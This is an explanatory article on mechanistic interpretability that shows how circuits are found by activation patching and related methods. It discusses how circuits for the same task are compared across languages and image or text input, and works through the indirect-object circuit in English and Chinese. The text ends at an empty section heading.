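# Same task, different circuits across languages and input modalities

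## Circuits and how patching finds them

Mechanistic interpretability research explains how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers studying language models usually choose one task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and look for the parts that do it, which they call a circuit. Several groups have compared the circuits a model uses for the same task in different languages, such as English and Chinese, or with different kinds of input, such as a question about a written list and the same question about a picture. The conclusions such a comparison can support depend a good deal on how the researchers found the circuits.

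### Inside a transformer

Almost all language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine how likely each token is to come next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers developed many methods for finding circuits, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

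The running vector at each token is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and it is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. If $h_i^l$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

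where $a_i^l$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $f_i^l$ the output of its MLP layer.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the stream at the current token. For example, suppose a model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a verb. The information that the subject is plural is at "keys", but the model computes the next word at "cabinet", so some head has to move that information to "cabinet". The MLP layer (called FFN, for feed-forward network, in some papers) works on each token separately. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own vector to the stream in proportion to the response.

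Because these outputs are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution and leave the rest of the sum unchanged.

### What counts as a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat a model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the connections through which one component's output feeds another. A circuit is the part of the graph responsible for one behaviour. A component is usually an attention head, an MLP layer or a single MLP neuron, depending on the study's level of detail. The circuit for a task is the smallest set of components that researchers have found sufficient to perform it, though Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that most studies test only whether the set is sufficient and don't claim that a smaller one would fail.

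In this literature, "task" also has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a task as a collection of minimal pairs together with a measure of performance. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the feature under study and have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the cabinet" by "is".

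### One patch, with numbers

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of the model with the state from another run and looks at what happens to the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs. The clean run processes the first prompt and stores the output of every head. The corrupted run processes the second prompt. The patched run processes the second prompt again, except that one head's output comes from the store. With invented logits, the three might look like this:

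| Run | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: "The keys on the cabinet" | 14.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Corrupted: "The key on the cabinet" | 9.0 | 11.0 | −2.0 |
| Corrupted, with one head's output from the clean run | 11.5 | 10.5 | 1.0 |

The corruption lowered the logit difference by 6, from 4 to −2. The patch brought back 3 of that, so the share recovered is

$$\frac{1.0-(-2.0)}{4.0-(-2.0)} = 0.5$$

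Copying one head's output from one run into the other recovers half of the difference between the two runs. The researcher repeats this for every head to map which ones matter. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, partly because the probability can miss components that work against that answer.

The patch can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. Restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and breaking it tests whether the behaviour needs it. Suppose two heads each carry the plural and either is enough. Breaking one changes nothing, while restoring either one fixes the answer. If the model needs both heads, breaking either one spoils the answer, and restoring only one doesn't fix it. Wang and colleagues found a similar redundancy in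 GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over a job only after an intervention disables the heads that normally do it.

Patching reveals only what depends on the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching in states from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that store the language of the prompt, and may leave the recall of the fact untouched. A circuit traced with two English prompts will therefore tend to omit any component that only registers that the text is English, because that component does the same thing in both runs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, say that the corrupted input largely defines the task. Anyone comparing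 circuits across two languages has to check that both the prompts and the minimal pairs match.

### Paths, and too many components to patch

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it. If patching head A changes the answer, A may act on the output directly or only through a later head B, and ordinary patching cannot distinguish the two. Path patching, introduced by Wang and colleagues, can distinguish them because it replaces a head's output only along the direct routes to a chosen receiver, which may be an input of a later head or the logits themselves. If A works entirely through B, patching the direct route from A to the logits has no effect. Wang and colleagues first found the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on back to the start of the sentence. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues,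 2023) extended the technique to any set of paths through a network. The technique shows where a behaviour happens but not what the parts there compute, and a result on one dataset does not in general carry over to another.

Patching requires a separate run of the model for each patch on each pair of prompts. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, and a study that treats every MLP neuron at every token as a separate component has far more to test.

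Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch instead of running each one separately. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the model's output would change if each internal value moved slightly. Multiplying the gradient at a component's output by the difference between that component's clean and corrupted outputs approximates the effect of the patch. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component.

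The estimate goes wrong where the logit difference levels off. In another invented example, a head outputs a single number, 10 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. As the output rises from 0 to 5, the logit difference rises from 0 to 4, and it stays at 4 for any output above 5. Corrupting this head therefore lowers the logit difference by 4. But the gradient at 10 is zero, so attribution patching gives the head a score of zero.

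Hanna and colleagues fixed this by borrowing integrated gradients, an older method for finding which input words matter. They run the model on blends of the two prompts, which is possible because the token vectors are just numbers, and average the gradients along the way. For a component $u$ the score is

$$(a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e-e')\right)}{\partial a_u}$$

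Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the component's clean and corrupted outputs, $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the two prompts, $L$ is the quantity whose change one wants to predict, and $m$ is the number of steps. Five steps were enough in their experiments. In the invented case, if the head's output changes linearly with the blend, the five steps fall at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The gradient is 0.8 at 2 and 4 and 0 at the other three, so it averages 0.32. Multiplying this by the change of −10 gives −3.2, close to the true change of −4.

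The corrected scores yielded better circuits than the plain ones on several tasks, though real patching still sometimes outperformed both. The method still depends on minimal pairs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that all the standard versions need a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one.

### Information flow routes

Sometimes there is no minimal pair. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had this problem when they compared English and Chinese in *The Same But Different*. English changes "walk" to "walked" in the past tense, but a Chinese verb keeps the same form. Swapping a present-tense Chinese prompt for a past-tense one therefore doesn't change the right answer, so patching has no difference to recover.

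They turned to a method from *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), which needs one prompt and one forward pass. Each state in the residual stream is a sum, and the method measures how much each part contributed to it. A part's closeness to the sum is the size of the sum minus the distance between the two, or zero if the result is negative. Sizes and distances are measured by adding up absolute values. Each part gets credit in proportion to its closeness. If the sum is (4, 2) and its parts are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the closeness values are 4 and 2, so the parts get two thirds and one third of the credit. The algorithm starts from the final state at the token under study, keeps every incoming connection whose share exceeds a threshold (typically a few per cent), moves down to the states those connections came from, and repeats. Ferrando and Voita report that this took 5 seconds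 for a batch of 50 prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an automated form of patching.

Ferrando and Voita also argue against patching itself. In one well-studied task, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. In the original study's corrupted prompt, the start year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the model used the same heads on both prompts, which makes sense because picking a number above 01 is still a comparison. When the start year ended in "00" instead, the heads that do the comparison became less important.

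The method also has a weakness: it collects everything that contributed, including general-purpose heads that appear for almost any prompt, so its circuits are larger and need a control task for comparison. It also changes nothing inside the model, so a high share shows only that a component supplied much of a state. Establishing that the answer depended on that component requires an intervention. Zhang and colleagues used both methods and looked for agreement, which seems the right policy.

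### Faithfulness

Once a study has a candidate circuit, it has to check that the circuit does the job. The usual test is to ablate everything else, meaning to remove the contribution of every component outside the circuit, and to measure how much of the model's performance remains. That share is the circuit's faithfulness. In the version that Mueller and colleagues recommend,

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

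where $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. In the example of the keys, the whole model scores 4. If ablation means substituting values from the corrupted prompt, then ablating everything amounts to running that prompt, which scores −2. A circuit that alone reaches 3.1 has a faithfulness of 5.1/6, or 0.85.

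Studies differ in how much of the model's performance they require a circuit to recover. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% with 1 to 2% of the edges, while Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, take the smallest circuit that exceeds 80%. The ratio can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer. It can also fall below 0, as it does for some GPT-2 circuits in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026).

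Ablation comes in several forms. Zero-ablation sets a component's output to zero. The component may never take that value normally, and later layers may rely on its usual level, so zero-ablation can break the model even when the component is irrelevant to the task. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts. Counterfactual ablation substitutes its output on the other half of the minimal pair, which has the advantage of being a value the model actually produces on ordinary text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares a set of well-known circuit studies and finds that no two ablate in quite the same way, so comparing scores across papers is risky.

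Counterfactual ablation also narrows what "sufficient" means, because the components outside the circuit still supply everything the two prompts share, such as their language, grammar and topic. An 85% faithful circuit is sufficient to supply the difference between "keys" and "key" inside a model that otherwise works as usual, but it would probably produce nothing sensible if run alone. A high score also doesn't make the circuit unique. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. Each would pass the test, so a study that found only one would miss half of what the model does.

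### Models that take images

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and produce text. Nikankin and colleagues study three VLMs with what they call an adapter architecture: Qwen2-7B-VL-Instruct, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B-it. A pretrained image encoder splits the image into patches and turns them into a sequence of vectors. A projection, the adapter, maps each vector into the space of the language model's token vectors (some models skip this step). The language decoder, a transformer of the kind described above, then receives the image and text vectors in one sequence and generates the answer.

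To the decoder, a picture is a run of extra tokens. They have residual streams like text tokens, the same heads and MLP layers act on them, and patching works on them without modification. Aligning a picture with text is awkward, though, because a picture of three bananas takes up many more positions than the words do, and no image patch corresponds to one particular word.

Researchers can use these tools to find a circuit for each form of a task, then compare the circuits to see whether the model computes in the same way what a person would call the same task. Earlier work gives reasons to expect either shared or separate circuits. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which models reuse circuitry across tasks that people would consider different, and others in which networks split what a person would see as a single concept according to its surface form.

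## What it means for two circuits to be the same

The claim that a model uses the same circuit for English and Chinese prompts could mean that the circuits found for each language consist of the same components, or that their components play the same roles. It could also mean that the circuits carry the same signals, so that later layers read an intermediate result in the same way whichever language it came from. Or it could mean that one circuit, or part of it, can do the other's job, which is called functional interchange. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

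### Four claims that come apart

Suppose a model makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish, and in both languages its circuit consists of two attention heads, A and B. On "The keys on the cabinet", A copies the subject's number (plural) to the last token, and B stops the nearer noun, "cabinet", from influencing the verb. On the Spanish version, B copies the number and A stops the nearer noun from influencing the verb. The two circuits have the same components, but anyone who assumed that head A did the same thing in both languages would be wrong.

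Now suppose that head A has the same role in both languages, copying grammatical number, but encodes it differently in each. In English it writes (1, 0) for plural and (−1, 0) for singular, and in Spanish it writes (0, 1) and (0, −1). Some neurons in a later layer read the first coordinate to choose between "are" and "is", and others read the second to choose between "están" and "está". If a researcher copies A's output from a plural Spanish prompt into a singular English one, the English neurons read 0 and favour neither verb.

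Signals can also match when the circuits cannot replace each other. Suppose head A handles English, head C handles Spanish, and both write (1, 0) for plural. If we replace A's output on a singular English prompt with C's output from a plural Spanish prompt, the answer changes from "is" to "are". But C responds only to Spanish nouns, so it writes nothing on English prompts, and an English circuit that keeps C active instead of A fails.

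Two circuits can be interchangeable without sharing any components. If A and C both copied the number in both languages, either would be enough, so a search might keep A as the English circuit and C as the Spanish one. Swapping them would not hurt performance in either language.

Comparing two lists of components tests only whether the components are the same. To test for shared signals, researchers copy internal states from one form of the task into the other. To test for shared roles, they examine what each attention head does. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, traced subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and treated location and role as separate questions. When a head ranked among the 20 most important in two languages, they compared how much of its attention went to the subject pronoun, to the verb's infinitive and to everything else. This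 is partial evidence about the head's role, because it shows where the head reads from but not what it writes.

### When two prompts pose the same task

Before comparing circuits, a researcher has to make sure that the two sets of prompts pose the same task. One requirement is that both sets contain the same information. Nikankin and colleagues built five tasks, each with a text and an image version, such as counting the bananas in a written list or in a picture. Their image generator often drew the wrong number of objects, so they checked every picture by hand. For questions about which sport an athlete plays, they removed photographs that gave the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a basketball, because a model could answer from the picture without recalling anything about the person.

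The answers have to be comparable too. Nikankin and colleagues used only questions with one-word answers, and when an answer still took several tokens, as some sums do, they scored only the first. Positions also have to line up, because averaging a component's importance over many prompts makes sense only if each position always holds the same kind of token, so they cut every written scene to 20 tokens. In another task they described objects by colour but not shape, because words like "sphere" vary in how many tokens they take.

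Tokenization causes more trouble across languages. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the final token alone. The Spanish pair "hablo" and "habla" qualifies if the tokenizer splits both words after "habl". If it keeps "hablo" whole but splits "habla", the model chooses between the two forms one token earlier, and the pair is excluded. The remaining verbs therefore depend on the tokenizer and may not be typical of the language.

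Some languages offer no minimal pair, as with the Chinese past tense. Gidi and colleagues had this problem with languages whose verbs never change with the subject, so they added a second measure, which records how much a patch raises the logit of the right word without comparing it to a wrong one. This measure works for every language, but it also picks up anything that makes the word more likely for reasons unrelated to grammar. Scoring one language with the comparison and another without it would make their circuits look different even if the model treated both languages alike.

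Accuracy matters because a circuit traced on prompts that the model gets wrong is partly a circuit for making mistakes. In Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic task, Qwen2-7B-VL correctly answered 99.2% of sums presented as text and 67.6% of those presented as images, so some of the difference between its circuits could come from the errors. They could hardly remove the accuracy gap, since they wanted to explain it. Gidi and colleagues discarded prompts that a model answered incorrectly, which gives a cleaner comparison but limits the conclusions to verbs the model can conjugate.

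### Measuring overlap

One way to compare circuits is to skip the step of deciding which heads belong to them. The researcher gives every head an importance score in each language and correlates the two lists. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the scores of head $i$ in the two languages, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all heads, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

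The correlation is 1 when the scores rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues scored each head by the share of prompts on which its contribution exceeded a threshold. Gidi and colleagues used the size of the patching effect and ignored its sign, which can change the correlation a lot. Suppose four heads have effects of 5, 3, 0 and 0 in one language and 5, −3, 0 and 0 in another. The second head promotes the right answer in one language and suppresses it in the other. The correlation is 0.49 with the signs and 1 without them. Ignoring the sign is reasonable when asking where a circuit is located, as they did, but the result then doesn't support any conclusion about what role each head plays.

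When a study has settled on two definite circuits, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For example, if a model has 1,000 components, with 100 in the text circuit, 200 in the image circuit and 40 in both, the union has 100 + 200 − 40 = 260 components. The IoU is therefore 40/260, or about 0.154.

Two random circuits would overlap as well. Each of the 100 components in a random text circuit has a 200-in-1,000 chance of belonging to a random image circuit, so about 20 would match. The union would then have 280 members, and the IoU would be about 0.071. Nikankin and colleagues correct for this with random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones:

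$$\mathrm{NIoU}=\frac{\mathrm{IoU}-\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1-\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

In the example, this gives (0.154 − 0.071)/(1 − 0.071), or about 0.089. A normalised score of 0 means chance overlap, and 1 means identical circuits.

The correction doesn't remove every effect of size. If all 100 components of the text circuit belonged to the image circuit, the IoU would be only 0.5 and the normalised score 0.46. Nikankin and colleagues' text circuits contain 7% of a model's components on average, and their image circuits 15%. Two whole circuits of those sizes cannot have an IoU above 0.47. Nikankin and colleagues compare the circuits separately for different parts of the prompt, so the maximum IoU varies, but a low score can still partly reflect unequal sizes.

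MLP neurons vastly outnumber attention heads, so a single IoU over both would almost entirely reflect the overlap in neurons. Nikankin and colleagues compute IoU separately for heads and neurons, then average the two.

### Swapping parts of circuits

Functional interchange tests whether part of one circuit can replace the matching part of another without loss of faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues divide each circuit by token position. The data positions hold the image or the text asked about, the query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last token, where the model produces the answer. To test the query part of the counting task, they

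1. take the text circuit and remove its components at the query positions;
2. put in the components that the image circuit has at those positions, which line up because the question is nearly the same in both versions;
3. run text prompts with only this hybrid circuit active, and ablate everything else;
4. measure faithfulness, then do the same in the other direction and average the two results.

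With $D$, $Q$ and $G$ for the data, query and generation parts, $L$ and $V$ for language and vision, and $F(c,T)$ for the faithfulness of circuit $c$ on task $T$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(F(c_L^D\cup c_{V\to L}^Q\cup c_L^G,\;T_L)+F(c_V^D\cup c_{L\to V}^Q\cup c_V^G,\;T_V)\Big)$$

where the arrows mark components whose positions have been translated from one version of the prompt to the other.

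The swap changes which components stay active but moves no activations between the text prompt and the image prompt. When the hybrid circuit runs on text, the heads borrowed from the image circuit compute their outputs from the text alone, and the values that replace ablated components come from another text prompt. A successful swap therefore means that the components that mattered for images can also do the job for text. It doesn't show whether they encode the result in the same way for both.

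Nikankin and colleagues normalise faithfulness after a swap so that 1 is the original circuit's faithfulness and 0 is the faithfulness that remains when they swap in the same number of random components. If the original circuit reaches 0.85, the hybrid 0.75 and the random version 0.35, the normalised score is (0.75 − 0.35)/(0.85 − 0.35), or 0.8. The score becomes unreliable when the removed components hardly mattered. Values of 0.85, 0.84 and 0.82 would give 0.67, even though the original and random versions differ by only 0.03.

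A simpler test runs one task's entire circuit on another task. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applies it to protein models whose task is to continue repeated stretches of amino acids. The circuit for approximate repeats had a faithfulness above 1 on exact repeats, so it also covers the easier task. The paper concludes that approximate repeats need some machinery beyond what the two tasks share. IoU can't reveal this one-way relation because it gives the same number in both directions.

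### High overlap between unrelated tasks

Many papers infer a shared mechanism from shared components. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which traces how models grade text, describes overlap across tasks as "established evidence of shared computation". In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two of the paper's grading tasks share at least about half of their components.

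Judging such a number requires knowing how much the circuits of unrelated tasks overlap. Li and Subramani (2026) measured this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, an easy and a hard set of school science questions, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model has to work out who receives something. For example, it should complete "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

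For each task, they scored every component on 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10% for each prompt. The task's circuit was the set of components kept for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers, and once with individual MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods: attribution patching with integrated gradients, and relevance patching (RelP), which changes how gradients flow back through the model.

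They then set a circuit's components to zero, left the rest of the model running, and measured how far accuracy fell on 200 new prompts. A faithfulness test instead keeps the circuit and disables the rest of the model. They also removed the other five tasks' circuits, one at a time. The specificity gap is the accuracy drop from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the others. If circuits capture what is special about a task, the gap should be large.

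| Components | Scoring method | Median share of a prompt's circuit found in the task circuit | Necessity | Specificity gap (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Necessity here is how much more accuracy the model loses from removing the circuit than from removing random components of the same number and type, divided by the model's normal accuracy.

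When the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. The circuits were also very similar, with an average IoU of 0.56 between two tasks under integrated gradients. In the Gemma 2 models, the circuits for true-or-false logic and IOI were identical, so a researcher who compared only those two tasks could have concluded that the model identifies an indirect object in the same way that it evaluates "true and (false or true)".

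Most of this overlap comes from the MLP layers. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components (attention heads and MLP layers) are MLP layers, but they make up almost the whole circuit for every task. Two random selections of 22 of these 26 layers would have an average IoU of about 0.73. Random circuits of the same size drawn from all 234 components would average only about 0.05, so normalising by size alone would make the overlap look highly significant.

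In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP layers and three attention heads appeared in all six circuits. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the current task.

A comparison between circuits needs an unrelated task as a control, because a component that the model uses for nearly every prompt will appear in both circuits whatever the tasks are. A random baseline can't account for this, because such components are far from a random sample. Zhang and colleagues included an unrelated task. The importance scores for English and Chinese IOI correlated at 0.72, which should be compared with the correlation of 0.48 between English IOI and an unrelated English task, rather than with zero.

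Li and Subramani's result also has limits. Their circuits contained most of a model's MLP layers (30 to 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B, for example), and zeroing that many would probably ruin any task, even if the tasks had separate mechanisms inside those layers. The neuron results suggest that the tasks do have separate mechanisms there. Removing RelP's circuits of heads and layers did only slightly more damage than removing random components, so their low specificity is less informative. Some of the models also did little better than guessing on the logic task, which left little accuracy to lose. The pattern did hold, however, when Li and Subramani replaced components with their average values instead of zero.

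Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task, but few of the same neurons recur from one prompt to the next, so a comparison across languages could find different neurons simply because the prompts differ. The circuit also depends heavily on the scoring method. For the same task, integrated gradients and RelP produced circuits of heads and layers with an average IoU of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between different tasks under integrated gradients alone. Comparing an English circuit from one paper with a Chinese circuit from another therefore makes little sense unless both papers used the same method.

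High component overlap with a known circuit doesn't guarantee that a circuit works. Hanna and colleagues used plain attribution patching to build an IOI circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the circuit earlier researchers had found by hand, but its faithfulness was 0%. A similar circuit for choosing a later year reached 51%. A circuit also depends on the connections between its components, which component overlap doesn't measure.

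### Low overlap between circuits that do the same thing

It is also unsafe to infer that two circuits use different mechanisms because they have different components. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for two circuits that both perform IOI and overlap as little as possible. After finding one, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, which gives an IoU of 4.1%, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Each circuit scored 100% on the task with every other edge in the model set to zero.

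When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to chance for choosing between the two names. The rest of the model still contained more than 90% of the other circuit's edges, so neither circuit is simply a backup for the other. Either the 96 shared edges matter a lot or the other edges left in the model interfere. The search was designed to find circuits that differ, so it shows that such pairs exist but not how often an ordinary search would return one.

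In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a pure copying task, in which the model should produce "D" after a sequence like "A B C D ... A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed sample. Three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits. However, edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In every model but the smallest, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

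A multilingual model has usually seen far more text in some languages than in others, so its circuit for a rarer language might look different just because the words are rarer. Researchers comparing languages should also repeat the search within one language as a baseline. If two English circuits for the same task have an IoU of 0.6, then 0.55 between English and Chinese is close to the highest score to expect.

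Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained six small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The same tests showed that the circuits differed in both function and structure. On the copying task, the tests could have missed accuracy advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points.

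Results can also mislead because many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Nikankin and colleagues' swaps also keep whole heads and neurons active, so a hybrid circuit may succeed partly through connections that neither original circuit needed. Their random baseline partly guards against this, because random components keep all their outgoing connections too.

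## The indirect-object circuit shared by English and Chinese

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a convenient task for comparing languages. Researchers had already worked out the English circuit in detail, and the task translates into Chinese almost word for word. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with this pair:

- When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a snack to
- 当玛丽和约翰去商店，约翰把小吃给了

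A literal gloss of the Chinese prompt is "when Mary and John go store, John [object marker] snack gave". The right continuation is "Mary" (玛丽). The names come in the same order in both prompts, but the English one ends with a preposition and the Chinese one with a verb.

### How the circuit finds Mary

A simple way to do the task is to list the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that carry out this procedure. Each head compares a query, computed from the current token's residual stream, with a key computed from the residual stream of each token up to that point. The better a token's key matches the query, the more attention that token gets.

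1. **Duplicate token heads** work at the second "John" (约翰). They attend to the first "John" and write into the stream that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
2. **Previous token heads** and **induction heads** get the same information by another route. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" (去). At the second "John", induction heads look for a token that came after an earlier "John", so they attend to "went". Induction heads usually help a model repeat a sequence it has seen before, but here the circuit uses them to locate the first "John".
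3. **S-inhibition heads** (S stands for subject) work at the last token, "to" (给了). They attend to the second "John", pick up the information about the repeat, and change the query of the next heads so that it matches "John" less well.
4. **Name mover heads** also work at the last token. They attend to names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Because "John" now matches poorly, most of their attention goes to "Mary".

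GPT-2 small has three main name movers, and their average attention to the indirect object is 0.59. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated the output each would produce if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the output promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The circuit also contains **negative name mover heads**, which attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The circuit also includes the backup heads mentioned earlier, which compensate so well that removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%.

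The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the place where it first occurred, but the place matters more. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from prompts that had altered position information. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they got by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from prompts with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. At this stage the circuit mostly passes along a pointer to a place in the sentence, which would be as useful in Chinese as in English.

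If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. With this addition, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the additional sentence alone didn't cause the errors.

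The 26 heads recover 87% of the model's logit difference when the other heads' outputs are replaced with their averages. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) instead replaced them with outputs from a prompt with the subject's name swapped, and the circuit's logit difference was 4.11, above the full model's 3.55. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads, but GPT-2 small cannot do the task without the MLP layers after the first. They also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

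### One model, two languages

Zhang and colleagues looked for this circuit in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters. They used 15 sentence templates. ChatGPT translated the templates and names into Chinese, and native speakers checked the translations. BLOOM ranked the right name above the wrong one on 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones. It ranked the right name first among all tokens on 96% of the English prompts and 93% of the Chinese ones. Because accuracy was so similar in the two languages, errors are unlikely to explain much of any difference between the circuits.

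The 0.72 correlation between English and Chinese IOI comes from running information flow routes on 50 prompts in each language. The unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense, correlated with English IOI at 0.48.

A correlation of 0.48 between such different tasks probably reflects the general-purpose heads that information flow routes pick up. In GPT-2 small, several of these heads were active on nearly every IOI prompt. They no longer appeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted each head's activity on similar prompts with three different names, which have no repeated name to detect. Zhang and colleagues noticed many of the heads common to English IOI and the past-tense task were also active in Chinese IOI. They suspected these heads were generic but did not measure how much they contributed to the 0.72 correlation.

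Generic heads could raise these correlations a lot. Suppose a model has 200 heads, and each task activates 20 of them on every prompt and never activates the rest. If ten of the 20 are generic, two tasks that share only those ten correlate at 0.44. If English and Chinese IOI also share five of the other ten, they correlate at 0.72. These correlations are close to the real ones, even though the two languages share only half of the task-specific heads. Real heads are not simply on or off, so this example doesn't give an estimate for BLOOM, but it shows that a correlation of 0.72 is possible with much less sharing than it seems to imply. Zhang and colleagues also don't give a correlation between two batches of English prompts, which would show how high the correlation can go.

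The stronger evidence comes from path patching, which relies on contrasting prompts and therefore mostly excludes generic heads. Zhang and colleagues traced the circuit back from the logits in each language and found largely the same heads at each step. They then used Wang and colleagues' tests of what the heads do and found that most heads play the same role in English and Chinese. They repeated the procedure in Qwen2-0.5B, another multilingual model, and again drew a single, largely shared circuit.

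This is good evidence that BLOOM uses many of the same components in the same roles for both languages. It is less clear how many, because Zhang and colleagues show the overlap in a diagram and report neither an intersection over union nor a faithfulness score for the circuits. They also did not move activations from one language to the other or run one language's circuit on the other's prompts, so the experiments don't test whether the signals match or whether the circuits are interchangeable.

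We should also expect a lot of sharing on IOI. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the roles of the duplicate token, previous token and induction heads on sequences of random tokens, which have no grammar or meaning. A head that can detect a repeat among random tokens doesn't need to identify the language. A shared IOI circuit is therefore weak evidence about whether languages share circuits for tasks that depend more on each language's grammar.

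### Two models, one language each

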